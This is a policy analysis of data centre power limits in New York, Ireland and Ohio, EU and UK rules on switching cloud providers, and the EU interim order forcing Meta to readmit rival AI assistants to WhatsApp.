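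The bill has the advantage of covering data centres that are already running. Those with a peak demand of at least 1 MW would have two years to meet efficiency goals set by a state authority, although the section creating the goals includes no penalty for missing them. Data centres with a peak demand of at least 5 MW would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040, and have an independent party verify this every year. A 30 MW site running at full power uses about 263 GWh a year, so it would need about 88 GWh of renewable electricity in 2030 and 237 GWh in 2040.

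Utilities would also have to put data centres of 20 MW or more in a separate customer class that pays the full cost of serving them. New Jersey passed a law on separate rates in July, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a campaigners' press release urging Hochul to do the same.

Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State called the bill's mandates "expansive and unworkable". Ed Nadeau, who leads a state association of pipe trades unions, told Inside Climate News that he was worried about losing construction jobs during the pause but did not oppose the rest of the bill. The bill requires union-level wages on data centre building sites, but the pause would stop new sites from opening.

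Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed an 18-month data centre moratorium in April, and by June legislators had proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen more states, according to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026).

### Ireland's freeze

Ireland's restrictions began with fears of blackouts. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU denied that this was a moratorium, but the criteria were so strict that they had the same effect, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

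EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, told the industry that it would offer no new connections around Dublin until 2028. It then agreed to consider applications case by case after the head of IDA Ireland, the state's investment agency, intervened (Business Post, *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes*). Despite this concession, EirGrid stopped talks with dozens of developers, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*.

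But projects that already had agreements could continue, and there were a lot of them. By June 2021 EirGrid had agreed to connect 1,800 MW of future data centres and had applications for another 2,000 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Interxion pauses plans for 300 million expansion in Dublin*. The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, has published what happened to electricity use:

| Year | Data centres' electricity use (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of national use |
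|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | – | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 20% | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 19% | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 24% | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 14% | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres' electricity use in Ireland rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025, while use by all other customers rose by 3%. The data centres' increase equals about 417 MW of average demand, less than a quarter of the capacity EirGrid had agreed to connect before the freeze.

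The freeze may still have slowed growth. Data centres' annual electricity use rose by 1,261 GWh in 2022 but by only 690 GWh in 2025, during a worldwide boom in building them. Nobody knows how much it would have risen without the freeze, and a shortage of equipment or customers could also have slowed growth. Too few customers seems the less likely cause, because an executive at the data centre company Equinix said in June 2025 that demand for space in Ireland exceeded supply.

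EirGrid forecasts that electricity use by Ireland's data centres will keep growing, reaching 14.6 TWh, or 31% of the country's electricity, in 2034. The forecast is based on connections that companies have already contracted, so data centres' electricity use can keep growing for more than a decade after a country stops signing new contracts.

### From electricity to gas

Some developers who could not get enough electricity from the grid tried to generate it from gas. In November 2023 Ireland's parliament published figures showing that 11 data centres had contracts to connect to the gas network, with a combined maximum load of 2,100 MW. Another 19 had made formal enquiries for about 8,100 MW (Oireachtas, 2023).

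The state had largely closed this route too. Government policy opposed "islanded" data centres, which run mainly on their own fossil fuel and have no grid connection. By June 2025, 15 data centres had waited up to three years for a decision on a gas connection, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). Two months later the gas network had pending applications from 17 very large users, ten of whom had planning permission. Together they wanted as much gas as six large power stations use at their peak.

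The CRU considered a moratorium on these connections and rejected it, partly because it could deter foreign investment and hold back new gas power stations. In June 2026 it instead proposed a cheaper gas supply that the network could cut when demand is very high. Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026) explains that the network could supply all 17 applicants on an average winter peak day. But in a one-in-50-year winter, it could be 9% short of capacity by 2033, or 18% on more cautious assumptions.

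Rory Monaghan, an energy engineer at the University of Galway, told the Irish Examiner that because of poor planning of the electricity grid, "data centres have to start consuming large amounts of gas" (*Proposed change to way data centres pay for gas*).

### Ireland's new conditions

In December 2025 the CRU replaced the freeze with conditions. A new data centre must have its own generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most power it can draw from the grid. Within six years of starting up, it must get at least 80% of its annual electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland.

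A company that wants a 100 MW connection in Ireland must provide a power plant or battery that the grid operator, EirGrid, counts as reliably supplying 100 MW. A battery that counts for half of its rated power would have to be rated at 200 MW. EirGrid decides when to run the plant or battery, which must be ready before the data centre can start. If the data centre uses 70 MW on average, or 613 GWh a year, 80% of that, about 491 GWh, must come from new renewable projects.

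If a data centre misses the 80% target, EirGrid can reduce the power it may draw or end its connection, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP*. The target is stricter than the rule behind the EU's basic renewable score, because certificates from an old dam would not count towards it. But it applies to a whole year's use, so a data centre could still run on gas on calm winter nights.

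Most of these duties do not apply to the smallest data centres, which draw less than about 1 MW. A&L Goodbody's *Data centres and the grid* (2026) reports that an environmental group has challenged the policy in court because it would let operators use fossil fuels on site for up to 20% of their energy. EirGrid has published its application rules anyway and warned companies that they proceed at their own risk. A connection offer can take seven and a half to 18 months, so it is too early to know how many companies will build on these terms.

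### Paying for reserved power in Ohio

A freeze on new data centres blocks serious and speculative projects alike. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data centres after 50 customers asked for a total of 30,000 MW, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). If the utility had built lines for all of them and half had never arrived, its other customers could have had to pay for the unused lines.

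In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff (a set of prices and contract terms) for new data centres above 25 MW. PUCO chose a plan backed by the state's consumer advocate and Walmart over a rival plan backed by Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Large customers usually pay for the energy they use and, separately, for the highest power they draw in a month. The second payment, called a demand charge, helps cover the cost of the lines and substations that have to be big enough for that peak. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a data centre must pay a minimum demand charge even if it uses much less than it reserved. Once it has passed an introductory period of up to four years, a site that reserves more than 75 MW pays for at least 57.5 MW plus every megawatt above 75. For a site that reserves 100 MW but uses only 40 MW, the minimum is:

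57.5 + (100 − 75) = 82.5 MW

The site would pay demand charges on more than twice the power it used. The minimum cannot exceed 85% of the reservation, a cap that takes effect at about 117 MW, so a site that reserves 200 MW pays for at least 170 MW. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

A data centre can end its contract early only after five years of full service, and must then pay another three years of minimum charges. Companies without strong credit and plenty of cash must provide a guarantee or collateral worth half the minimum charges for the whole contract. The utility adds together small facilities at the same location, so a company cannot avoid the tariff by splitting up a project.

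The queue shrank at each step, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026):

| Stage | Data centre demand |
|---|---|
| Original requests | 30,000 MW |
| Developers paid for an engineering study | About 13,000 MW |
| Developers signed contracts | 5,642 MW |

AEP Ohio credits the tariff with filtering out speculative projects. The first drop supports this. A study costs at most $100,000, which is trivial for a data centre, and applicants only had to show that they controlled a site. Developers who gave up at that point were probably not close to building anything. They may also have asked several utilities to supply the same project.

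The second drop is harder to interpret, because it came after developers had seen the full cost. Some of those projects may have been speculative too, but others may have moved to a cheaper state.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is fighting the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, says the 30,000 MW figure was always speculative and that AEP never used it for planning. Its complaint that AEP's forecasts are too high has some support. In September 2025 AEP (2025) reduced the 13,000 MW of paid study requests by 15% and gave the regional grid operator a figure of 11,100 MW for new data centres in Ohio, almost twice what developers later signed for.

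The tariff has not stopped data centres from coming to Ohio. AEP had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, and the total is now almost 18,000 MW. Peak demand from all of AEP Ohio's customers has recently been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW. The older contracts are exempt for now, so the tariff's protections cover less than a third of the contracted capacity.

### Household bills

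Data centres can raise household bills in two main ways. A utility may build power lines for them and spread the cost across all its customers, which Ohio's tariff is meant to prevent. Data centres also compete with households for electricity from a limited supply of power stations, and a local tariff does much less to prevent the resulting price rises.

The second effect is already large in the region that includes Ohio. Its grid operator, PJM, holds auctions to ensure there are enough power stations to meet future demand. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centres accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for 2025–26. Utilities pass most of this cost on to customers. Because the calculation includes forecast demand, households may be paying for data centres that nobody will build.

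The industry replies that data centres cover the costs they create. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that they were paying the full cost of their electricity service. But the commission also estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation.

New demand can lower bills by spreading the fixed cost of the grid over more customers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. This is good evidence that data centres don't always raise bills. It is a less reliable guide to the next few years, because many grids have since used up the spare capacity they had in that period.

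### Where the computing goes

Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, claimed that the freeze was sending tens of billions of euros of investment to other countries, according to RTÉ's *Call for clarity on Ireland's data centre policy*. It is plausible that some projects moved, since Duggan (2025) found in *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* that investment in new Irish sites had largely stopped. But the industry group was campaigning to end the freeze, and companies were building data centres all over Europe anyway, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

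Estimates of the economic harm to Ireland need similar care. The consultancy KPMG warned in a report that limits on data centres could lead to the loss of up to 94,000 jobs, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres ‘help secure 94k Irish jobs’*. Most of these jobs are in the wider economy, and many of the companies concerned could presumably use data centres abroad. The government department that commissioned the report asked for changes to a draft. Its minister denied that officials had tried to suppress anything, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (2026).

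Companies can move computing work away from places that limit data centres. Philip Lee advises data centre operators facing gas cuts to shift work to sites in less constrained areas, or to postpone training runs. Since a data centre in Ohio can process a New Yorker's chatbot question, New York's pause does little to control how New Yorkers use AI or how AI companies treat them.

Like air permits, the rules in New York, Ireland and Ohio apply regardless of what a site's AI models can do. They depend mainly on how much power the site can draw. This narrow scope may have a legal benefit, because a federal ban on state AI laws would probably not cover an environmental permit.

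A limit on megawatts also does not cap the amount of computing. An existing 40 MW data centre can double its computing without a new grid connection by replacing its chips with ones that do twice as much work for the same electricity. In New York, it might not need a new state permit either.

Limits on data centres could restrict AI more generally if enough places adopted them. Legislators across the US have proposed more than 300 bills on data centres, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026), though many would not limit construction. A real shortage of computing power would raise its price and force companies to drop some uses of AI. They would probably drop the least profitable uses, which may not be the most harmful.

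## Rules on switching cloud providers in the EU and the UK

Limits on new data centres could raise the price of computing, but rules on switching cloud providers should lower it, because a customer who can easily leave has more bargaining power. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers switching rights since September 2025. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission brought the two largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, under the stricter Digital Markets Act (DMA). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found similar problems in 2025 but accepted voluntary commitments.

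### What ties a customer to its provider

AWS has about 28% of the world market, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026). The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft each take up to 40% of customer spending in the UK. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and stayed there until 2025, according to *Brussels vs. Brussels*, a commentary from the US think tank CSIS.

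Large market shares could mean that customers are stuck or that they like the service. British customers told the CMA that they value the companies' new products, but its inquiry also found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year.

The best-known barrier to switching is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its data centres, but proprietary features are usually a bigger barrier. A company that rents plain servers can move its software fairly easily, but providers also sell their own databases, security controls and tools for running AI models. Software written for one provider's database may not work with another's.

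Software licences can also tie customers to a cloud provider. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers on Azure. A company that depends on this software may therefore pay more on a rival's cloud even if the rival's computing is cheaper.

Many large customers also promise to spend a certain amount over several years in return for a discount. If they move work to another provider, they may spend less than they promised and owe the difference. The CMA examined these agreements in its inquiry but did not find that they harmed competition.

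Suppose the travel company with the chatbot pays its cloud provider $200,000 a month, and a rival offers the same service for 10% less. The figures in the table are invented.

| Cost of moving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Egress fee for 500 TB at $0.05 per GB | $25,000 |
| Five engineers rewriting software for eight months, at $15,000 a month each | $600,000 |
| One extra month at the old provider during the move | $200,000 |
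| Shortfall on the spending promise | $175,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 |

The company would save $20,000 a month, so it would take 50 months to recover the cost of moving. Abolishing the egress fee would shorten that to just under 49 months, which is unlikely to change the company's decision. If licences cost $20,000 a month more on the rival's cloud, the company would save nothing by moving.

Egress fees matter more to a company that uses two clouds at once. If the travel company keeps its customer records with one provider, runs its chatbot on another's cloud and sends 100 TB a month between them, it pays $5,000 every month.

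The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching providers "at least to a degree". If they cut the cost of rewriting from $600,000 to $100,000, the travel company's move would pay for itself in 25 months. This $500,000 saving is 20 times as large as the saving from abolishing the fee.

### The Data Act

The Data Act covers nearly every cloud service sold in the EU, whatever the provider's size. It entered into force in January 2024, and most of its rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge a departing customer no more than the provider's own cost of the move. After that date, they may not charge any switching fees, including egress fees.

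A provider may require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move with the customer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can also ask for longer. Afterwards, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

The provider's duties depend on the service. If it rents out basic servers and storage, it must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new supplier. For more complex services, it must offer open interfaces and let the customer export their data in a common format. AWS has responded by publishing a register of the data formats used in its more than 200 services.

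But a provider doesn't have to reveal trade secrets or rebuild its products to run on a rival's cloud. The travel company would get its data out but still have to rewrite its software. The law also permits penalties for ending a contract early, so the company could still have to pay the $175,000 shortfall despite the ban on switching charges. After January 2027, a provider can still charge egress fees to a customer that uses two clouds at once, but the fees can't exceed the provider's costs.

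### How AWS and Azure became gatekeepers

The Commission normally identifies gatekeepers by company size and number of users. The company must have had an annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

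Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the financial test, and both were already gatekeepers for other services, but their clouds did not meet the user thresholds. Cloud providers sell mostly to businesses. If a million people book holidays on a website that runs on AWS, Amazon's contract is with the travel company. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that such contracts make it hard to count individual users.

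The DMA also lets the Commission designate a service that does not meet the thresholds, but only after an investigation. The Commission must show that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that the service is an important gateway between businesses and their users, and that its position is entrenched and durable. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the relevant evidence includes the provider's size, the difficulty of switching, and how the service fits into the rest of the company's business.

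The European Commission opened its investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025 and reached its preliminary view in June 2026. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the final reasons for the designation. The Commission found that AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to leave. It also found that the companies' large investments in AI reinforce this position.

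Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until 8 June 2027, to comply. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. A tenth of AWS's 2025 revenue of $128.7 billion is almost $13 billion, and Amazon's maximum is higher because the rest of its turnover also counts.

Two of the DMA's duties are most relevant to switching. Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users from switching between software and services accessed through its platform. Microsoft could not, for instance, obstruct an Azure customer who wanted to replace Microsoft's database with a rival's. Article 6(9) requires free data portability, including continuous, real-time access, so a customer could keep an up-to-date copy of its data with another provider instead of exporting everything when it leaves.

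Both articles protect "end users", however, and the DMA treats a company that uses a platform to serve its own customers as a "business user". The travel company could count as a business user because of its booking site. Article 6(10) gives business users similar access to their data, but they have no equivalent of Article 6(6). The Commission will have to decide who counts as an end user of a cloud.

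Kirkwood notes that few of the other duties were written for cloud services. Rules on search rankings, pre-installed apps and messaging have little to do with renting servers. Article 5(8) seems more relevant, because it stops gatekeepers from making customers sign up for one core service to use another. But it does not clearly prevent Microsoft from charging more for its database software on AWS than on Azure, because a higher price is not a requirement to sign up.

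A few general duties fit cloud services better. Gatekeepers may not impose disproportionate conditions on customers who want to end a contract. They also may not use business customers' private data to compete with those customers, which matters to an AI company that rents computing power from a rival.

Alongside the other two investigations, the Commission opened a third into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). The third investigation covers obstacles to connecting different clouds, bundled products, restricted access to data and one-sided contract terms. The Commission planned to report after about 18 months, around May 2027, and could then update the DMA's duties. Amazon and Microsoft may therefore have to finish complying with one set of rules just as the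 Commission proposes another.

### The UK's voluntary commitments

The CMA's inquiry ran from October 2023 to July 2025. It concluded that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power and that egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's licensing limited customers' choice. The CMA's main recommendation, recorded in its *Cloud services market investigation*, was that it should consider giving both companies "strategic market status" for their cloud services. This status is the UK's rough equivalent of a gatekeeper designation, but the CMA writes requirements for each company instead of applying a fixed list.

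In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open a cloud designation inquiry for now. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision. The board thought commitments from the two companies would be faster, and it also considered the government's instruction to use the new powers in a way that supports growth.

AWS extended its free data-transfer period for departing customers from 90 days to 180, and Microsoft extended its own from 60 days to 180. Customers qualify even if they move only one service. Both companies also promised to charge no more than cost for data sent between clouds, to connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's, and to consider rivals' requests for better technical links.

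| | EU Data Act | DMA designation | UK commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nearly all cloud providers | AWS and Azure | AWS and Microsoft |
| Moving data out when leaving | Free from 12 January 2027 | Free for end users | Free for 180 days |
| Using two clouds at once | Egress at cost | Continuous access to data | Egress at cost |
| Who enforces | National authorities | European Commission | No regulator |
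| Maximum fine | Set by each country | 10% of worldwide turnover | None |

Kip Meek, who had chaired the CMA's inquiry, called the decision "a perfectly sensible and pragmatic approach" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller British cloud provider, replied that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce. He is only partly right, because the companies agreed to write the new terms on egress fees into customers' contracts, which would let a customer sue over a wrongful charge. If a direct connection worked badly, nobody could sue, but the CMA could open the inquiry it had postponed.

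The CMA promised to review progress after six months and published the result on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reports that both companies had dropped fees for departing customers and made direct connections to rivals' data centres. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds and to move applications from one cloud to another. In November it asked software developers for evidence on both subjects (*Business software and cloud services*, CMA, 2026). These subjects are more closely related to the expensive part of the travel company's move than egress fees are.

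Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the next update is due in spring 2027 and that the CMA has not ruled out a full designation inquiry. The October review described what the companies had done, but that does not show that more customers were switching.

The commitments left out Microsoft's licensing, on which the CMA had seen no material progress. The CMA opened a separate inquiry into Microsoft's business software in May and proposed in October to give the company strategic market status in that area. The proposal covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. The CMA wants to examine early on how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than its Copilot assistant. Microsoft says all its products are already open and interoperable. The CMA must decide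 by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

### Is a cloud a gateway?

*Clouded Judgment* (2026), a response to the Commission's preliminary view by the US think tank ICLE, argues that the Commission confused being large with being a gatekeeper. An app store stands between a software company and its customers, whereas AWS is an input, like electricity, and a travel company's customers do not reach the company "through" AWS in any way they would notice. If businesses' dependence on a supplier were enough to make it a gatekeeper, the paper argues, any large supplier of an essential business service could be one.

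The Commission has also applied the law more narrowly before. It declined to designate the social network X and accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com were not important gateways, even though both email services met the user thresholds. It had designated only one service below the thresholds, Apple's iPadOS, which had about eleven times the required number of business users and nearly enough end users.

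The best reply is that the DMA lists cloud computing among the services that can qualify. ICLE accepts this, and also that the law covers services that affect end users indirectly. Legislators are unlikely to have included cloud services only to exclude them all for not resembling an app store. Still, the Commission has to prove its case for each provider, and Amazon and Microsoft can challenge the decisions in the EU's General Court, which has already annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace for poor reasoning.

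ICLE disputes that the companies' position is entrenched, pointing to falling prices, shifting market shares and customers that use several clouds. These are good signs of competition for new business, but they may not help a customer whose software already depends on one provider. ICLE also asks why the Commission left out Google. The obvious reason is that Google is much smaller, at least in the UK, according to the CMA.

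The paper is less convincing when it cites the UK as a model of restraint, because the CMA's own inquiry had recommended that it consider designation, and its review of the commitments found that the companies had more to do.

### Two laws for one problem

CSIS warns that AWS and Microsoft will have to follow two EU laws with different deadlines and rules on data: the Data Act, which national authorities enforce, and the DMA, which the Commission enforces. Different deadlines are inconvenient, but a company can meet both by meeting the earlier one. The rules on personal data are more likely to conflict, since a provider may have to make data easier to share under one law and get consent before combining it under another. The joint guidance that CSIS recommends would help.

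CSIS also suggests that compliance costs could strengthen AWS and Azure, because smaller European providers have less money for lawyers. This makes sense for the Data Act, which binds all providers, but little sense for the DMA designations, which bind only AWS and Azure. CSIS itself thinks the Commission is unlikely to designate the European providers. AWS says the designations could deter investment in Europe. That is possible, but if AWS invested less, it would give up business in a market where demand for AI computing is growing quickly.

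A stronger objection is that the Data Act has barely had time to work. Unekbas points out in *Why Use the Digital Markets Act for Cloud?* that the Data Act was written specifically to make switching easier. When he wrote, it had applied for little more than half a year, and the Commission had not drawn up the "Cloud Rulebook" meant to help customers use it. Even when the Commission made its designations, the ban on switching charges would not take effect for another five weeks, so nobody could yet measure its effect.

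Unekbas accepts that the DMA and the Data Act are not substitutes. The DMA allows much larger fines, and it can place extra duties on Amazon and Microsoft without burdening their smaller rivals. *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, from the campaign group Open Markets Institute, argues that the two companies have used their dominance to "lock in customers, lock out competitors". If that is right, waiting could leave more customers locked in, because companies are now choosing where to build their AI systems and will find it harder to move them later. But the Commission would have a better case for the extra duties if it had first shown where the Data Act falls short.

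Unekbas also writes that the Commission is understaffed "by its own admission", though he gives no figures. Some evidence supports this. When the Commission proposed the DMA in 2020, it planned for about 80 enforcement staff, and the law now covers seven gatekeepers with several dozen services. The Commission also shared the cloud investigations with the Dutch competition authority. But it finished the designations within three weeks of its 12-month target, so any shortage did not delay them much. Checking whether data portability works across hundreds of technical services will take more people than deciding that AWS is important enough to designate.

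The law firm Steptoe's commentary *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* describes other parts of the CMA as "starved of staff". It makes this remark in passing while arguing against the Microsoft inquiry, so the remark is weak evidence of a shortage.

### What happened when phone numbers became portable

Telephone companies used to have a similar hold over their customers, who lost their numbers if they left. Regulators ended this by making numbers portable, and economists have measured the effects.

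The closest parallel involves American businesses with toll-free 800 numbers, which became portable in May 1993. The economist Brian Viard (2007) compared contracts that AT&T signed with business customers before and after the change, and found that AT&T reduced its margins once customers could take their numbers elsewhere. Customers who stayed could also benefit, because AT&T risked losing them.

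In November 2003, mobile customers in the United States became able to keep their numbers when they changed carriers. Minjung Park (2011) estimated that prices fell by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. If easier switching cut cloud prices by 5%, the travel company would save $120,000 a year without moving anything to another provider.

The speed of the transfer seems to matter. Sean Lyons (2006) compared countries and found that phone number portability increased switching and reduced prices where moving a number took five days or less, but not where it took longer. Cloud customers in the EU may have to give two months' notice and then wait another month or more.

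A phone number is also much easier to move than a company's software. It works the same way on every network, and the new company can supply an almost identical service on the first day. Making 800 numbers portable removed most of the cost of leaving AT&T, whereas abolishing the egress fee removes 2.5% of the travel company's cost of switching. The phone studies are good evidence that lower switching costs can reduce prices, but a ban on egress fees will probably achieve less than number portability did. Common standards for databases, logins and AI tools would be a closer equivalent to a portable number.

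### Safer or only cheaper?

Most of the likely benefit of easier switching is lower prices. Cheaper computing would let companies use more AI, including in ways that harm people. If a warehouse moves the software that scores its pickers from Azure to a cheaper cloud, the pickers will get the same scores.

A better safety argument concerns outages. According to Kirkwood, a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. A hospital that runs an important AI system on two clouds could keep it going if one failed. A right to leave with two months' notice would not help during a three-day outage, because the hospital would already need a working copy on the second cloud. Cheap data transfers and direct connections between clouds would therefore help it more than a free exit.

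Easier switching could also let customers drop a provider whose AI tools leak data or make dangerous mistakes. This depends on customers noticing the problem and caring about it. Some will care more about price, and a few will want a provider that checks less on how they use its services.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers vet their largest customers, but a customer that can move its work quickly can look for a more lenient provider. The plan could still work in a competitive market if every provider had to make the same checks, though a regulator would have more companies to supervise, and the smaller ones might have fewer staff to do the checking.

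Portability can create security risks. Once phone numbers were easy to move, criminals began transferring victims' numbers to phones they controlled and using them to break into bank accounts. US regulators tightened the rules in 2023, twenty years after mobile numbers became portable. A tool that continuously exports a company's data would be a similarly attractive target, because a thief with an administrator's login could send a copy of everything to another cloud. Providers will need to check who is asking for the data without making those checks a new barrier to leaving.

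Cloud rules affect where a company can run its AI. The company also needs a way to reach users, and the EU's order opening WhatsApp to rival AI assistants addresses that need.

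## The EU order opening WhatsApp to rival AI assistants

AI companies can offer their assistants on WhatsApp without persuading users to install another app. A user adds the assistant's phone number as a contact and types a question. WhatsApp passes it to the company through an API that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, built for businesses, and the answer arrives as an ordinary message. In October 2025 Meta banned rival general-purpose assistants from this API and kept its own, Meta AI, in the app. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit the rivals free of charge while the Commission investigates whether Meta has broken competition law.

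### From a ban to a fee

Meta opened the API to businesses of every size in May 2022. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, joined in April 2023, and Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity followed over the next two years. The competition law scholar Schrepel (2026) writes in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that from November 2024 these assistants paid nothing to reply to users. ChatGPT's WhatsApp service had over 50 million users, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Bids Farewell To WhatsApp* the day after the service closed.

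The ban applied to companies whose main offering on WhatsApp was AI, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. A travel company could still use a chatbot to answer questions about its bookings, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT on the app.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans new general-purpose assistants and gives existing ones three months to leave |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens its investigation |
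| December 2025 | Italy's competition authority orders Meta to suspend the ban there |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect for existing assistants |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission warns Meta that it may order access |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta announces a fee in place of the ban |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee |
| 13 May 2026 | Meta offers a month of free access |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders free access |

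The fee was between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country. A developer whose assistant split one answer into three messages paid the fee three times, as an example in Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) shows. A user who received ten messages a day would have cost the developer between €14.70 and €39.69 over 30 days. Few developers could recover that from users of a free assistant.

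Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it added Meta's ban on rival assistants to that case on 25 November 2025. Its order the following month protected access for Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users, but from 16 February 2026 Meta charged assistants for every message they sent there. An order to open a platform achieves little if the owner can choose any price. The European Commission had left Italy out of its own case, according to its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), but added Italy when it objected to the fee.

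### The emergency power

Long investigations can let harmful practices in digital markets become so entrenched that a final decision cannot reverse their effects. The researcher Carla Farinhas argues that the Commission has come to recognise this, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*. The Commission's case against Google over its shopping search service ran from 2010 to 2024, and winning after that long does little for a rival that lost its customers in the first year.

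Interim measures are temporary orders that the Commission can impose before it has proved its case. It must show an apparent infringement of competition law and an urgent need to prevent a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The WhatsApp order came six months after the Commission opened its investigation and less than five months after the last rivals had to leave. That is much faster than the Google case, but the order is provisional and the main investigation is still going on.

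The Commission had used this power only once since its current competition procedures took effect in 2004. In October 2019, it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers. Broadcom settled about a year after the investigation opened and promised to suspend such arrangements for seven years. According to Steptoe, the Broadcom decision also established that the harm can develop gradually. This helped the Commission in the WhatsApp case, because users drift towards one assistant over months or years.

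The Commission's caution is partly explained by an older case. In 2001 it imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of data on medicine sales. The EU court suspended the measures within a few months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and thought the harm could be reversed. The Commission later withdrew the measures.

### Why Android Auto mattered

In its full decision, published on 20 October 2026, the Commission finds that Meta has apparently dominated the market for consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. Dominance is legal, so the Commission also had to show that Meta was apparently abusing it.

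Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company can usually refuse to share its infrastructure with a rival unless the rival cannot do without it. Meta would have had a good defence under this test, because even 50 million WhatsApp users were a small part of ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI put at 800 million people a week in October 2025.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the test in February 2025, in a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to allow the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging stations onto the system. Clifford Chance (2025) explains that Enel's app was a potential competitor because Google Maps could have added the same functions. The Court held that if a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse even when access is not indispensable.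 The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible, and it may charge an appropriate fee for adapting the platform.

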